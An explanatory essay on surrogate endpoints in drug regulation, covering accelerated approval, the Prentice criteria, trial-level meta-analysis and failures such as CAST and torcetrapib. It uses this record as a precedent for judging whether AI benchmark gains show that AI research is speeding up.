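# Surrogate endpoints and accelerated drug approval as a precedent for reading AI benchmark gains

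## What surrogate endpoints are and why the comparison with AI arises

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in a clinical trial in place of the outcome patients care about, because they expect it to predict that outcome. A cancer trial may measure whether tumours shrink instead of whether patients live longer, and a trial of a blood pressure drug may measure blood pressure instead of counting strokes. Drug regulators have approved medicines on such measurements for decades. Since 1992, a separate US route called accelerated approval has allowed this for serious diseases before anyone has proved that the measurement predicts the benefit, on condition that the company then tests for the benefit directly.

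Some drugs approved on surrogate endpoints later proved to help patients and others did not, and the record is now long enough to learn from. It is relevant to AI because models' scores on standard tests have risen fast, and many observers infer from them that AI is speeding up AI research. This inference, like the one from a surrogate endpoint to a patient's health, uses something quick to measure to judge something slow to observe.

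### Markers and outcomes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs, shares a glossary with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, 2016). It defines an endpoint as a precisely specified variable that researchers analyse statistically to answer a trial's question. A clinical endpoint directly measures how a patient feels, functions or survives. A biomarker is a characteristic that indicates normal biology, disease or the body's response to a treatment, such as the amount of virus in the blood or the size of a mass on a scan. By definition, a biomarker is not a measure of how a patient feels, functions or survives. Doctors use most biomarkers for other purposes, such as diagnosis or choosing which patients to treat. A biomarker becomes a surrogate endpoint when a trial uses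 it as a substitute for a clinical endpoint.

Cancer trials supply the running example here, with definitions from the FDA's *Clinical Trial Endpoints for the Approval of Cancer Drugs and Biologics* (2018):

- Objective response rate is the proportion of patients whose tumours shrink by a preset amount and stay that way for a minimum time. This is what "the drug shrinks tumours" usually means.
- Progression-free survival is the time from randomisation (the moment when chance assigns a patient to the new drug or the comparison treatment) until the tumour grows by a set criterion or the patient dies, whichever happens first.
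- Overall survival is the time from randomisation until death from any cause.

Overall survival is hard to dispute because a date of death needs no interpretation. A drug can lengthen progression-free survival without lengthening anyone's life, because the measured time ends at tumor growth on a scan or at death, whichever comes first. The result also depends on when the scans happen and who reads them. If doctors scan one group more often than the other, they will find its progressions sooner. Unlike the two time measures, response rate can be measured without a comparison group, because the FDA attributes tumor shrinkage to the drug and not to the natural course of the disease.

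The same measurement can be a clinical endpoint in one setting and a surrogate in another. The FDA may accept tumour shrinkage as a benefit in its own right, as a surrogate good enough for ordinary approval, or as a surrogate good enough only for accelerated approval, depending on the disease, the size and duration of the effect, and the tumour's location. In the 1970s, the agency usually approved cancer drugs on response rate. In the early 1980s, after talks with its cancer advisers, it decided to ask for more direct evidence, such as longer survival or relief of symptoms, which response rate did not always predict. It later gave tumour measurements more weight again, as drugs with larger effects on tumours arrived.

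### Why trials use surrogates

Trials use surrogate endpoints mainly to save time. *Accelerated Approval*, the FDA's page for patients, explains that it takes far less time to show that a drug shrinks tumours than to show that patients live longer. Surrogates can also make trials smaller. Strokes are rare enough that a trial must follow many people to record a useful number of them, but it can measure blood pressure in every participant. Many trials with different drugs have shown that lowering systolic pressure lowers the risk of stroke, which is the standard example in the FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*.

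A less obvious reason to use surrogate endpoints is that survival can be an imprecise measure of what a drug does. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) points out that some patients die of unrelated causes, and others go on to further treatments when the first one fails, which makes the comparison less clear. An earlier endpoint avoids part of this problem. Survival also becomes harder to use as medicine improves. The FDA's draft guidance *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials* (2025) calls overall survival a gold standard but says that where patients already live a long time, the follow-up needed to show a gain may be impractical.

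Using surrogates to shorten trials also saves money. *Proxy Praxis* (Institute for Progress, 2025) estimates that each extra year of a trial can cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars, partly in running costs and partly in lost years of exclusive sales. Surrogates are therefore common. The FDA approved 45 percent of new drugs on a surrogate endpoint between 2010 and 2012.

Waiting for survival data also carries risks. Ellenberg noted that patients who are ill now may miss an improved treatment while a survival trial runs, but if doctors adopt a treatment based on early data, current and future patients may take one that is useless.

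### Validated, or only reasonably likely

The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group distinguishes three levels of surrogate endpoint by the strength of the evidence behind them, which affects what kind of approval they can support. A validated surrogate, such as blood pressure, has a clear mechanism and strong clinical data showing that an effect on the marker predicts a specific benefit. A company can use it to win ordinary approval without running a further trial to show the benefit directly. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong rationale, based on biology or patterns of disease in populations, but too little clinical data to count as validated. It can support accelerated approval, with a confirmatory trial to follow. A candidate surrogate is still under evaluation.

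These labels apply to a marker only in a particular use. In the FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*, undetectable HIV in the blood is listed for ordinary approval, while reduction of amyloid plaques in Alzheimer's disease, the basis for approving the disputed drug aducanumab, is listed only for accelerated approval. Durable tumour response and progression-free survival appear under both routes, depending on context. The FDA warns developers not to assume that a surrogate suitable for one programme will suit another. Progression-free survival, for example, predicts overall survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer, according to the Institute for Progress.

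A surrogate's listing in the FDA's table is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *Confirming Hope*, the Federation of American Scientists objects that the FDA lists more than 200 surrogates without stating how strong the evidence is for any of them, and that reviews have found many "validated" ones poorly supported. "Validated" is best read as a regulatory status that should be backed by good evidence but sometimes isn't.

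### HIV and the 1992 rule

Accelerated approval came out of the AIDS epidemic. According to *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context*, the activist group ACT UP confronted officials at the FDA and the National Institutes of Health around 1989 and won changes that sped up drug approvals by two years or more. The marker available for judging drugs was the CD4 count, the number of a type of white blood cell that HIV destroys. In July 1991 an FDA advisory committee backed the drug didanosine (ddI) because it improved CD4 counts. The members had serious reservations and required the company to submit clinical results as soon as it had them.

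The committee reviewed the results in 1992. BioWorld, a trade news service, reported that patients on the lower of two doses had significantly fewer deaths and new AIDS-defining illnesses, counted together. The committee voted seven to two to reaffirm its support. "Today, I think, on balance, we have been proved right," said the FDA's commissioner, David Kessler. The data only partly supported him, since they gave no evidence that patients on ddI lived longer, and the higher dose showed no significant clinical benefit.

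That December the FDA turned the practice into a regulation, *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* (1992). One critic had objected during the consultation that the rule would let belief replace evidence. Officials replied that the agency had already approved drugs on surrogates such as blood pressure and cholesterol, and that companies would have to complete proper trials afterwards or face quick withdrawal of the drug. They wrote that whether a marker is reasonably likely to predict benefit "is inevitably a matter of judgment", and acknowledged that some trusted markers had already failed.

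Other critics asked why a new rule was needed when the FDA had approved ddI and a related drug, zalcitabine (ddC), without one. Those two approvals already had safeguards. The trials of clinical benefit were nearly complete, a government institute was overseeing them, and the manufacturers had agreed in advance to a fast withdrawal if no benefit appeared. The rule was meant to secure similar safeguards when circumstances were less favourable.

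CD4 counts predict well which patients will fall ill, but they turned out to be a middling surrogate. In Concorde, a large trial of the drug zidovudine (AZT) in infected people without symptoms, the drug affected CD4 counts but made no difference to disease progression or deaths. Ellenberg took this as a further reason to doubt the marker. Viral load, the amount of HIV genetic material in the blood, was a much better surrogate. The FDA first agreed to count it towards accelerated approval. Until then, BioWorld reported, a rise in CD4 cells had been "the only sure bet" for such approval.

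In 1996 companies, academics and government scientists pooled their data to see whether regulators should rely more on viral load. *Collaborative Analyses*, a set of slides by the retired FDA official Jeffrey Murray, presents the results. In one company's trials, patients whose viral load stayed down for about four months or longer had less than a third of the non-responders' risk of progression. But this compares individual patients, and healthier patients might simply respond better. A separate review of 13 trials compared treatment groups, which is closer to what a regulator needs. Eleven of the trials showed a clinical effect, and every treatment group whose viral load fell clearly further than the control group's also did better clinically. "Clearly further" meant by at least 0.3 to 0.5 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, which is an additional cut of half to two-thirds.

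In July 1997 the advisory committee accepted viral load for ordinary approval as well. The FDA's *Antiretroviral Drugs Using Plasma HIV RNA Measurements* (2002) says that reductions over about 24 weeks could support accelerated approval, and suppression lasting at least 48 weeks could support ordinary approval. Seachrist reported that the panel's chair, Scott Hammer, called the evidence "extraordinarily strong" but still wanted a firm commitment to studies after approval. By then, trials that waited for patients to become ill were becoming unworkable. Murray recalls that when the virus rebounded, patients and doctors would no longer wait for illness to follow.

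Accelerated approval mostly succeeded in its founding case, HIV. Success came more easily there than it might elsewhere, because a single virus causes the disease and the marker is a count of that virus. Accelerated approval has since shifted toward cancer, a harder case. *Recent Trends in Medicaid Spending and Use of Drugs* counts accelerated approvals by drug and use. HIV and AIDS accounted for 16 of the 40 approvals from 1992 to 2001, and cancer accounted for 28 of the 30 in 2020.

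### The same question about AI

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. It might consist of several hundred bugs in real software, with automated tests that check whether the model has fixed each one.

A time horizon summarises results of this kind in more intuitive units. Evaluators time skilled people on tasks that range from minutes to days, run the model on the same tasks, and find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A time horizon of four hours means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person four hours. The model may finish in ten minutes, and the time horizon does not measure whether it could do a person's job for an afternoon.

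AI research acceleration is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up AI research. If a laboratory achieves in six months what would have taken twelve without AI, the factor is two. This is hard to measure because nobody observes the same laboratory doing the same work without AI, just as nobody observes how long a treated patient would have lived untreated. Drug trials address this with a control group, but AI research as a whole has none, and people also disagree about how to measure its progress.

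A benchmark score relates to research speed roughly as tumour shrinkage relates to survival. Both are real effects that can be measured quickly and plausibly contribute to the outcome that matters. A cancer drug that leaves the tumour growing will seldom prolong life, and a model that cannot write working code will not speed up much research. But a drug can shrink a tumour and also poison the patient, and a model can write excellent code for a laboratory whose progress depends on something else, such as computing time for experiments. People rely on benchmarks, as they do on surrogates, because the results come sooner. An evaluator can score a new model in days, while a change in the pace of research takes months or years to show.

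The comparison is imperfect, since a benchmark can be weaker evidence than tumour shrinkage in one respect and stronger in another. Tumour shrinkage happens inside the patient, whereas a benchmark usually tests the model alone, outside any research team, which makes it more like a test of a drug on cancer cells in a dish. But much of AI research is programming, so a good software benchmark samples part of the work in question. Direct attempts to measure acceleration also exist, and they deserve more weight than any inference from scores.

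Misreading the scores could do harm either way. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, each generation of models could arrive sooner than the last, leaving less time to test it or write rules for it. A government that inferred this acceleration from scores alone might halt useful work over a false alarm, or push its own laboratories into a race. The opposite error, missing a real acceleration because the scores don't show it, is easier to overlook. Ellenberg describes a trial of interferon gamma for a rare immune disorder in which the drug gave strong protection against serious infections, but the laboratory markers that were supposed to explain its benefit did not change. Scores on a benchmark where every leading model is already near the maximum could likewise stay flat while research sped up.

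## How statisticians test whether a marker predicts benefit

The case of CD4 counts showed that a regulator has to know whether a treatment that improves the marker also improves the outcome, and by how much. It isn't enough to know that patients with good marker values do well.

Statisticians have worked on this question since the late 1980s and have two main tests. One uses a single trial to check whether the marker accounts for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. The other uses many trials to check whether treatments with larger effects on the marker also had larger effects on the outcome. The single-trial test came first but proved very hard to apply, and comparing trials is now one of the most common methods.

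### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, defined a surrogate by what a trial could conclude from it. A marker qualifies if a test of whether treatment affects the marker is also a valid test of whether treatment affects the true outcome. Write $Z$ for the treatment (1 for the new drug, 0 for the comparison), $S$ for the surrogate and $T$ for the true clinical endpoint. $f(T \mid Z)$ is the distribution of outcomes among patients on treatment $Z$. The definition is then:

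$$f(S \mid Z) = f(S) \iff f(T \mid Z) = f(T)$$

Under Prentice's definition, a treatment affects the marker if and only if it affects the outcome. The definition covers only whether an effect exists, not how large it is. Prentice chose this looser link because it would be much easier to apply than a quantitative one.

Checking the definition directly would take a large number of trials, so researchers use criteria that they can apply to one. The usual list has four:

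- Treatment affects the marker: $f(S \mid Z) \neq f(S)$.
- Treatment affects the outcome: $f(T \mid Z) \neq f(T)$.
- The marker predicts the outcome: $f(T \mid S) \neq f(T)$.
- The marker captures the whole effect of treatment on the outcome: $f(T \mid S, Z) = f(T \mid S)$.

Full capture, the demanding condition, means that once you know a patient's marker, knowing which drug they took doesn't improve your forecast of their outcome. Suppose the marker is complete disappearance of the tumour. Among patients whose tumours disappeared, the death rate must be the same on both drugs. The two drugs must also have equal death rates among patients whose tumours did not disappear. A drug with lethal side effects breaks this condition. So does a drug that shrinks many tumours partway, because those patients may live longer even though their tumours never disappeared.

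Prentice's main example was breast cancer screening, where colleagues in Seattle were studying whether a diagnosis of advanced cancer could replace death as the endpoint. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without the diagnosis have almost no risk of dying from breast cancer. It also has to be narrow enough that women with the diagnosis have the same risk whether or not they had screening. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

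A marker can satisfy these criteria for some treatments but not others. Prentice observed that blood pressure might be a surrogate for heart disease in a comparison of blood pressure drugs, but is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol. He ended the paper "somewhat pessimistic" about the concept of a surrogate as he had defined it.

### Why full capture is hard to verify

The obvious test is to estimate the treatment's effect on the outcome, adjust for the marker, and see whether any effect remains. The marker passes if the remaining effect is not statistically significant. Small trials often miss real effects, so a marker can pass without capturing the treatment's whole effect, and it passes more easily when the data are weak.

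Freedman and two colleagues proposed in 1992 to estimate the captured share instead. If $\beta$ is the treatment's effect on the outcome and $\beta_S$ is what remains after adjustment for the marker, the proportion explained is

$$PE = 1 - \frac{\beta_S}{\beta}$$

and full capture would give a value of 1. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, tried this on two large trials in advanced ovarian cancer, with time to progression as the marker for survival. The answer was 1.34, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.73 to 1.95. A marker cannot explain 134 percent of an effect. The figure came out that way because the remaining effect had the opposite sign. In a trial in an eye disease they got 0.61, with an interval from −0.19 to 1.41, which is compatible with almost any conclusion.

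The instability comes from dividing by $\beta$, which is often close to zero. A small $\beta$ also makes it hard to meet the requirement that treatment affect the outcome. In the same two ovarian trials, the effect on survival had a p-value of 0.079, so strictly the marker failed Prentice's criteria whether or not it captured the treatment effect. Only trials that have already shown a survival benefit can meet this requirement, and those trials did not need a surrogate.

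Adjusting for the marker creates a further problem that larger trials do not solve. Randomisation makes the two treatment groups comparable, but adjustment compares patients who ended up with the same marker value, and those patients may differ in other ways. Someone whose tumour vanished on a weak drug may have had a more treatable cancer than someone who needed a strong one. Newer methods, known as causal mediation analysis, divide a treatment's effect into a part that runs through the marker and a part that bypasses it. *SurroPilot* (Li and Wei, 2026) describes these methods as resting on explicit causal assumptions, so they make the problem easier to see but do not remove it.

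### Comparing trials as well as patients

Buyse, Molenberghs and their colleagues dropped the attempt to prove full capture. Their method takes a set of randomised trials that all measured both the marker and the outcome, and works in two steps. The first step estimates two treatment effects in each trial. For patient $j$ in trial $i$:

$$S_{ij} = \mu_{Si} + \alpha_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Sij}$$

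$$T_{ij} = \mu_{Ti} + \beta_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Tij}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the treatment's effect on the marker in trial $i$, and $\beta_i$ is its effect on the outcome. The $\mu$ terms are the trial's averages without the new treatment, and the $\varepsilon$ terms are each patient's deviations from the averages for their treatment group in that trial.

The second step treats each trial as a single point and fits a line through the points:

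$$\beta_i = \lambda_0 + \lambda_1 \alpha_i + e_i$$

This gives two measures. The individual-level association is the squared correlation between the patients' departures, $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$. It is high if, among patients in the same trial on the same treatment, those with better markers also have better outcomes. The trial-level association, $R^2_{\text{trial}}$, is the share of the variation in $\beta_i$ across trials that the line explains. If it is 1, you could calculate a treatment's effect on survival exactly from its effect on the marker, while if it is 0, a straight line through the marker effects wouldn't help you predict the effect on survival.

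A marker can have a strong individual-level association and no trial-level association. Some tumours both shrink more easily and kill more slowly, so patients whose tumours shrink will live longer on average whatever the drug does. If a new drug produces extra shrinkage in patients whose disease then takes its usual course, response rates rise but survival doesn't change. Schultzberg (2026) proved in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, which applies trial-level tests to AI evaluations, that full capture in Prentice's sense doesn't guarantee a trial-level association either.

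The method is more practical than Prentice's criteria because it does not require any trial to show a significant effect. A trial in which the drug changed neither the marker nor survival still adds a useful point to the graph. Variety among the trials also helps, because a line that holds across different populations and regimens is more likely to hold for the next one.

The method needs patient-level records from many trials, all with long follow-up. Buyse and colleagues tested their full model on simulated trials that differed little from one another. The standard fitting procedure worked 98 percent of the time with 50 trials and 44 percent with ten. Simpler versions of the model can be used with fewer trials, but their results are less reliable.

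Statisticians have no agreed threshold for an adequate $R^2_{\text{trial}}$. *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials*, a re-analysis of lung cancer trials, uses a scale that rates values above 0.9 as excellent, above 0.75 as very good, above 0.5 as good, above 0.25 as moderate, and anything lower as poor.

### The surrogate threshold effect

*Surrogate threshold effect* (Burzykowski and Buyse, 2006) proposed a measure that is more specific than a rating and is expressed in the marker's own units, so a company can compare a new drug's marker result with it directly. The measure uses a 95 percent prediction interval around the fitted line, the range in which the survival effect of one new trial should fall. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest marker effect at which the bottom of that range reaches zero. A drug whose marker effect exceeds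 the threshold can be expected, with the stated confidence, to have some benefit on the outcome.

In this invented example, five trials measured a drug's effect on a marker and on survival, using scales where zero means no effect and higher is better. The last column shows what the survival effects would be if every trial were ten times closer to the line.

| Trial | Effect on marker | Effect on survival | Value on fitted line | Survival effect with gaps cut tenfold |
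|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.014 | 0.018 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.02 | 0.042 | 0.036 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.070 | 0.075 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.098 | 0.092 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.126 | 0.129 |

The line has a slope of 0.28, so each extra 0.1 on the marker goes with an extra 0.028 on survival. $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ is about 0.39, which the lung cancer scale would call moderate. Treating each trial's effects as exactly known, the lower prediction limit for a new trial with marker effect $x$ is

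$$l(x) = -0.014 + 0.28x - 3.18 \times 0.064 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{(x - 0.3)^2}{0.1}}$$

The 0.064 is the typical distance of a trial from the line, and 3.18 is the multiplier for a 95 percent interval when a line is fitted to five points. The square root grows as $x$ moves away from 0.3, the average marker effect in the five trials, because the line is less certain farther from that average.

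Suppose a new drug matches the best marker effect so far, 0.5. The line predicts a survival effect of 0.126, but the interval runs from −0.13 to 0.38, so the drug might well shorten lives. The lower limit peaks at about −0.13, near a marker effect of 0.47, and then falls because the uncertainty about the slope grows faster than the predicted benefit. Since the lower limit never reaches zero, this marker has no surrogate threshold effect, and no result on it would predict a benefit at this level of confidence.

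With the gaps cut tenfold, the slope is still 0.28, but $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ rises to 0.98 and a threshold appears near 0.14, which four of the five trials would have cleared.

More trials would also have helped, though less. If the original line and scatter were known exactly, from an unlimited number of trials, the threshold would be about 0.50, which only the best of the five reached. Molenberghs, Alonso and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies*, make the same distinction between a marker's potential validity and the validity that the available trials can establish. They also warn against trusting an $R^2$ from so few points. In data from five schizophrenia trials, they got consistently higher values of $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ when each point was a trial than when each point was one of the 176 investigators who had treated the patients.

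### Breast cancer: strong across patients, weak across trials

Early breast cancer is the clearest real case of the two associations differing. Some patients have drug treatment before surgery, and a pathologist then examines the tissue the surgeon removes. If the pathologist finds no invasive cancer in the breast or nearby lymph nodes, the patient has had a pathological complete response. The result is available within months, while recurrences and deaths can take years to occur.

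The FDA set up an international group, CTNeoBC, to test whether this response could serve as a surrogate. Cortazar, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Pathological complete response and long-term clinical benefit in breast cancer*, pooled 12 trials with 11,955 patients, followed for a median of about five years. Eighteen percent of the patients had a complete response. At any given time, their death rate was about 0.36 times that of the other patients (95 percent confidence interval 0.31 to 0.42). The ratio was 0.48 for event-free survival, which ends when the cancer becomes inoperable, returns or spreads, or the patient dies. In triple-negative cancer, an aggressive type, the ratio for death was 0.16. The overall associations remained after the researchers adjusted for age, tumour stage, grade and subtype.

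The trial-level analysis used ten randomised comparisons with 9,440 patients. The treatment's effect on complete response was a very weak predictor of its effect on later outcomes. $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ was 0.03 for event-free survival (confidence interval 0.00 to 0.25) and 0.24 for overall survival (0.00 to 0.70). The first interval lies entirely within the range rated poor on the lung cancer scale, while the second is too wide to support a firm conclusion.

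Clearing the tumour may still be useful despite these results. In most of the trials, the better drug raised the complete response rate by only 1 to 11 percentage points. Suppose responders die at 0.36 times the rate of other patients, entirely because of their response. By a rough calculation, raising the response rate from 15 to 20 percent would then lower the overall death rate by less than 4 percent, a difference that trials of this size cannot reliably detect. Cortazar and colleagues adjusted for the imprecision of each trial's estimates, but they could not make up for the lack of trials with large differences in response.

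The group also thought the association might be missing because most of the trials mixed several types of breast cancer, which may respond differently to the same drug, and few used drugs aimed at a particular type. The exception was a trial of trastuzumab, which targets the protein HER2. The drug raised the rate of complete responses from 15 to 35 percent and the share of patients free of events at five years by 13 percentage points, although some patients also received it after surgery. The group hoped that trials of targeted drugs in a single type of cancer would show the association.

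So far the evidence has not supported that hope. Squifflet and colleagues later pooled trials of drugs against HER2 in patients with HER2-positive cancer. The ASCO Post's *Pathologic Complete Response as Surrogate for Event-Free and Overall Survival* reports that complete response was still a weak surrogate for both outcomes.

Regulators still accept pathologic complete response as a basis for faster approval. *Trial-level prediction of long-term outcome based on pathologic complete response* (2018) notes that both the FDA and its European counterpart have published guidance on using it, although three meta-analyses, including CTNeoBC, had found no strong trial-level association. Cortazar, who worked at the FDA, and the rest of the CTNeoBC group thought that a drug with a marked increase in complete responses could still be reasonably likely to extend survival, because individual responders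 do so well. They based this judgment on individual-level evidence and biology. It may be right for a very large effect, but the pooled trials offer little support for extending it to a modest one.

### A marker that passed, and a close relative that did not

Buyse and colleagues tested time to progression in advanced ovarian cancer, the marker with a "proportion explained" of 134 percent, across four trials. The trials included 1,194 patients and all compared the same two drug combinations. $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ was 0.94 and the individual-level value was 0.89, so they concluded that time to progression could replace survival as the endpoint in this disease.

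Four points are too few to fit a line reliably, so the group treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate small trial, which gave 50 points. Some hospitals had only a handful of patients, so a few lucky ones could improve both the marker effect and the survival effect, which can make the association look stronger than it is. A model that separates out this shared chance variation gave almost the same value, 0.95, but with a standard error of about 0.10 instead of 0.02. The association is probably strong, but less certain than it first appears. It also comes from a single comparison of older chemotherapies, so Prentice's warning about carrying a surrogate over to other treatments applies.

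A trial that stopped at progression would also finish only somewhat earlier, because most of these patients died within a year of progression. In general, a marker measured shortly before the outcome tends to predict it more reliably but saves less time.

Even a surrogate closely related to the final outcome can be unreliable, however. The same paper examined a trial in macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys sight, and tested whether the change in vision at six months could stand in for the same measurement in the same patients at one year. $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ was 0.69 and the individual-level value was 0.48. The trial-level figure would count as good on the lung cancer scale, but Buyse and colleagues judged both values too low for a reliable surrogate.

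### How much evidence stands behind accepted surrogates

Experts now broadly agree on what counts as good evidence for a surrogate. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* sets out a three-level framework commonly used by agencies that decide whether a health system should pay for a drug. The lowest level is biological plausibility, the next is individual-level association, and the highest, which counts most, is trial-level association. A reporting standard for trial protocols, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, also calls for evidence of both kinds of association. It criticises one protocol for justifying a measure of arterial stiffness by its correlation with heart disease and death, and contrasts it with another that supported systolic blood pressure with a meta-analysis of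 randomised trials.

Many surrogates in use do not meet this standard. The Federation of American Scientists cites a review of 15 studies in which the FDA had tested surrogates for cancer drugs. Only one study found a strong correlation with overall survival. A more recent review found that most surrogates behind FDA approvals for non-cancer chronic diseases lacked high-strength evidence of any association with clinical outcomes.

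In the cancer studies, researchers looked for a strong association with survival and mostly did not find one. A marker can also lack high-strength evidence because nobody has done the analysis, and some of these untested markers may turn out to be good. A cancer marker that fails to predict longer survival could still predict symptom relief, which also matters. Even so, a patient or doctor who assumes that an accepted surrogate has passed a trial-level test will often be wrong.

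The FDA sometimes demands such a test in public. In 2024 its cancer advisers considered whether minimal residual disease, the traces of cancer that remain after treatment, could serve as an endpoint in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Two research groups presented separate analyses using the meta-analytic framework, according to *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (2026).

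But the agency's stated standard has become looser. Its officials used to say that a surrogate for ordinary approval usually needed at least a meta-analysis of trials linking it to a clinical outcome. More recently, the Federation reports, they have described weighing a range of sources, including biological mechanism and population studies. This matters most for ordinary approval, where the company doesn't have to run a confirmatory trial. More than half of the drugs that the FDA designated as breakthroughs and then approved by the ordinary route relied on surrogates in their main trials.

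## Why a drug can improve the marker and not the patient

A weak trial-level association shows that a marker fails to predict what treatments do for patients, but not why. In *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), Fleming and DeMets offered the explanation researchers still cite. They mapped the causal routes between a disease, a drug, a marker and the patient's outcome, and described four arrangements in which the drug's effect on the marker is a poor guide to its effect on the patient. They called their diagnoses of particular failures speculative, because how a disease or drug works often remains unclear even in retrospect. Most of the failures they examined fitted more than one arrangement.

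### Four causal arrangements

The marker may play no part in how the disease causes harm. People with more high-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol, the "good" kind, have fewer heart attacks, so raising it seemed like a way to prevent them. Armitage, Holmes and Preiss (2019), in *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events*, describe a trial that gave dalcetrapib or placebo to 15,871 patients who had recently had a heart attack or a related emergency. The drug raised HDL by about 25 percent and left low-density lipoprotein (LDL), the "bad" kind, unchanged. After a median of 31 months, 8.3 percent of the dalcetrapib group and 8.0 percent of the placebo group had suffered a major event such as a heart attack or stroke, and the investigators stopped the trial for futility. Inherited variants that change HDL alone also show no link with heart disease,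 according to Nurmohamed, Ditmarsch and Kastelein (2021), in *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*.

Fleming and DeMets had a similar concern about a trial of finasteride for preventing prostate cancer, which was still running when they wrote. The trial counted cancers found by biopsy. About 30 percent of men over 50 have a prostate cancer that causes no symptoms, but fewer than 3 percent will die of one, so the drug could prevent many cancers without preventing any deaths.

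A disease can also do harm by several paths, with the marker on only one of them. A drug that acts on that path alone will help patients less than the marker suggests. The Concorde trial, which compared immediate with deferred AZT in 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms, may be an example. Immediate treatment kept CD4 counts higher by 30 to 35 cells per cubic millimetre, but over three years 175 people in that group fell ill or died, against 171 in the deferred group. HIV may have done damage that CD4 counts don't reflect, or the gain in CD4 cells may have been too small to matter.

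A drug can also help patients through a mechanism that doesn't involve the marker. Interferon gamma, described earlier, cut serious infections by 70 percent without changing the markers of how well white blood cells kill bacteria. The investigators originally planned to give the control group placebo so briefly that they could have compared only the markers. If they hadn't lengthened the trial before it began, they would probably have discarded an effective drug.

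Finally, the drug may have effects on the patient that are unrelated to the disease. Fleming and DeMets thought this was usually the most plausible explanation. For example, sodium fluoride was once a common treatment for osteoporosis. In a four-year trial with 202 women, it raised bone density in the lower spine by 35 percent, but the women on fluoride had 163 new spinal fractures against 136 on placebo, and 72 fractures elsewhere against 24. The investigators concluded that fluoride made bones denser but also more brittle.

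Even if a disease harms patients only through the marker, a drug can change the marker too little or too briefly to help them. Fleming and DeMets feared this would happen with protease inhibitors, which were then new and lowered the amount of HIV in the blood (viral load) sharply but briefly. Their fear did not come true, and viral load became an accepted surrogate the next year.

### The arrhythmia drugs

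Many people have extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, and those who do are almost four times as likely to die of cardiac complications. Cardiologists reasoned that suppressing these beats would save lives. The drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppressed them effectively, and the FDA approved all three for patients whose irregular rhythms were life-threatening or caused severe symptoms. More than 200,000 people a year in the United States were taking the drugs before anyone had tested whether they reduced deaths.

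The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began to test this in 1987. Its patients had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. *Preliminary report* (1989) explains that the investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and randomised only the 1,727 whose extra beats they could suppress. This design favoured the drugs, because everyone who took one in the trial had already responded on the marker. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, adds that 1,455 of these patients entered the comparison of encainide or flecainide with placebo, and that neither they nor their doctors knew who was taking which.

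The investigators stopped that comparison in April 1989, when 56 of 730 patients on the two drugs had died, against 22 of 725 on placebo. The final count, reported in NEJM Journal Watch, was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, after an average of ten months. That is 8.3 percent against 3.5 percent, or one extra death for about every 21 patients treated. Sudden deaths, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, numbered 43 on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The investigators stopped the moricizine comparison in August 1991, also because of excess deaths.

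When the final analysis appeared, nobody had established how the drugs killed patients, but the most likely explanation is a harmful effect of the drugs themselves. CAST's patients had milder arrhythmias than those the FDA had approved the drugs to treat, and the investigators said they did not know whether the result applied to anyone else. But the trial did refute the argument for treating people with few or no symptoms, which rested on the marker alone.

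### Torcetrapib

Torcetrapib, like dalcetrapib, blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL and into other particles, including LDL. It was the more promising drug because it also lowered LDL, a marker supported by much better evidence.

The main trial, ILLUMINATE, enrolled 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. All of them took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL in the torcetrapib group had risen 72 percent and LDL had fallen 25 percent. Nurmohamed and colleagues give a rule of thumb under which a fall in LDL of that size should eventually prevent about one cardiovascular event in eight. Instead, 6.2 percent of the torcetrapib group had a major cardiovascular event, compared with 5.0 percent of the others. In the torcetrapib group 93 patients died, compared with 59 of the others, a death rate 1.58 times as high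 (95 percent confidence interval 1.14 to 2.19). The investigators had planned to follow patients for about four and a half years but stopped the trial in December 2006, after a median follow-up of 550 days.

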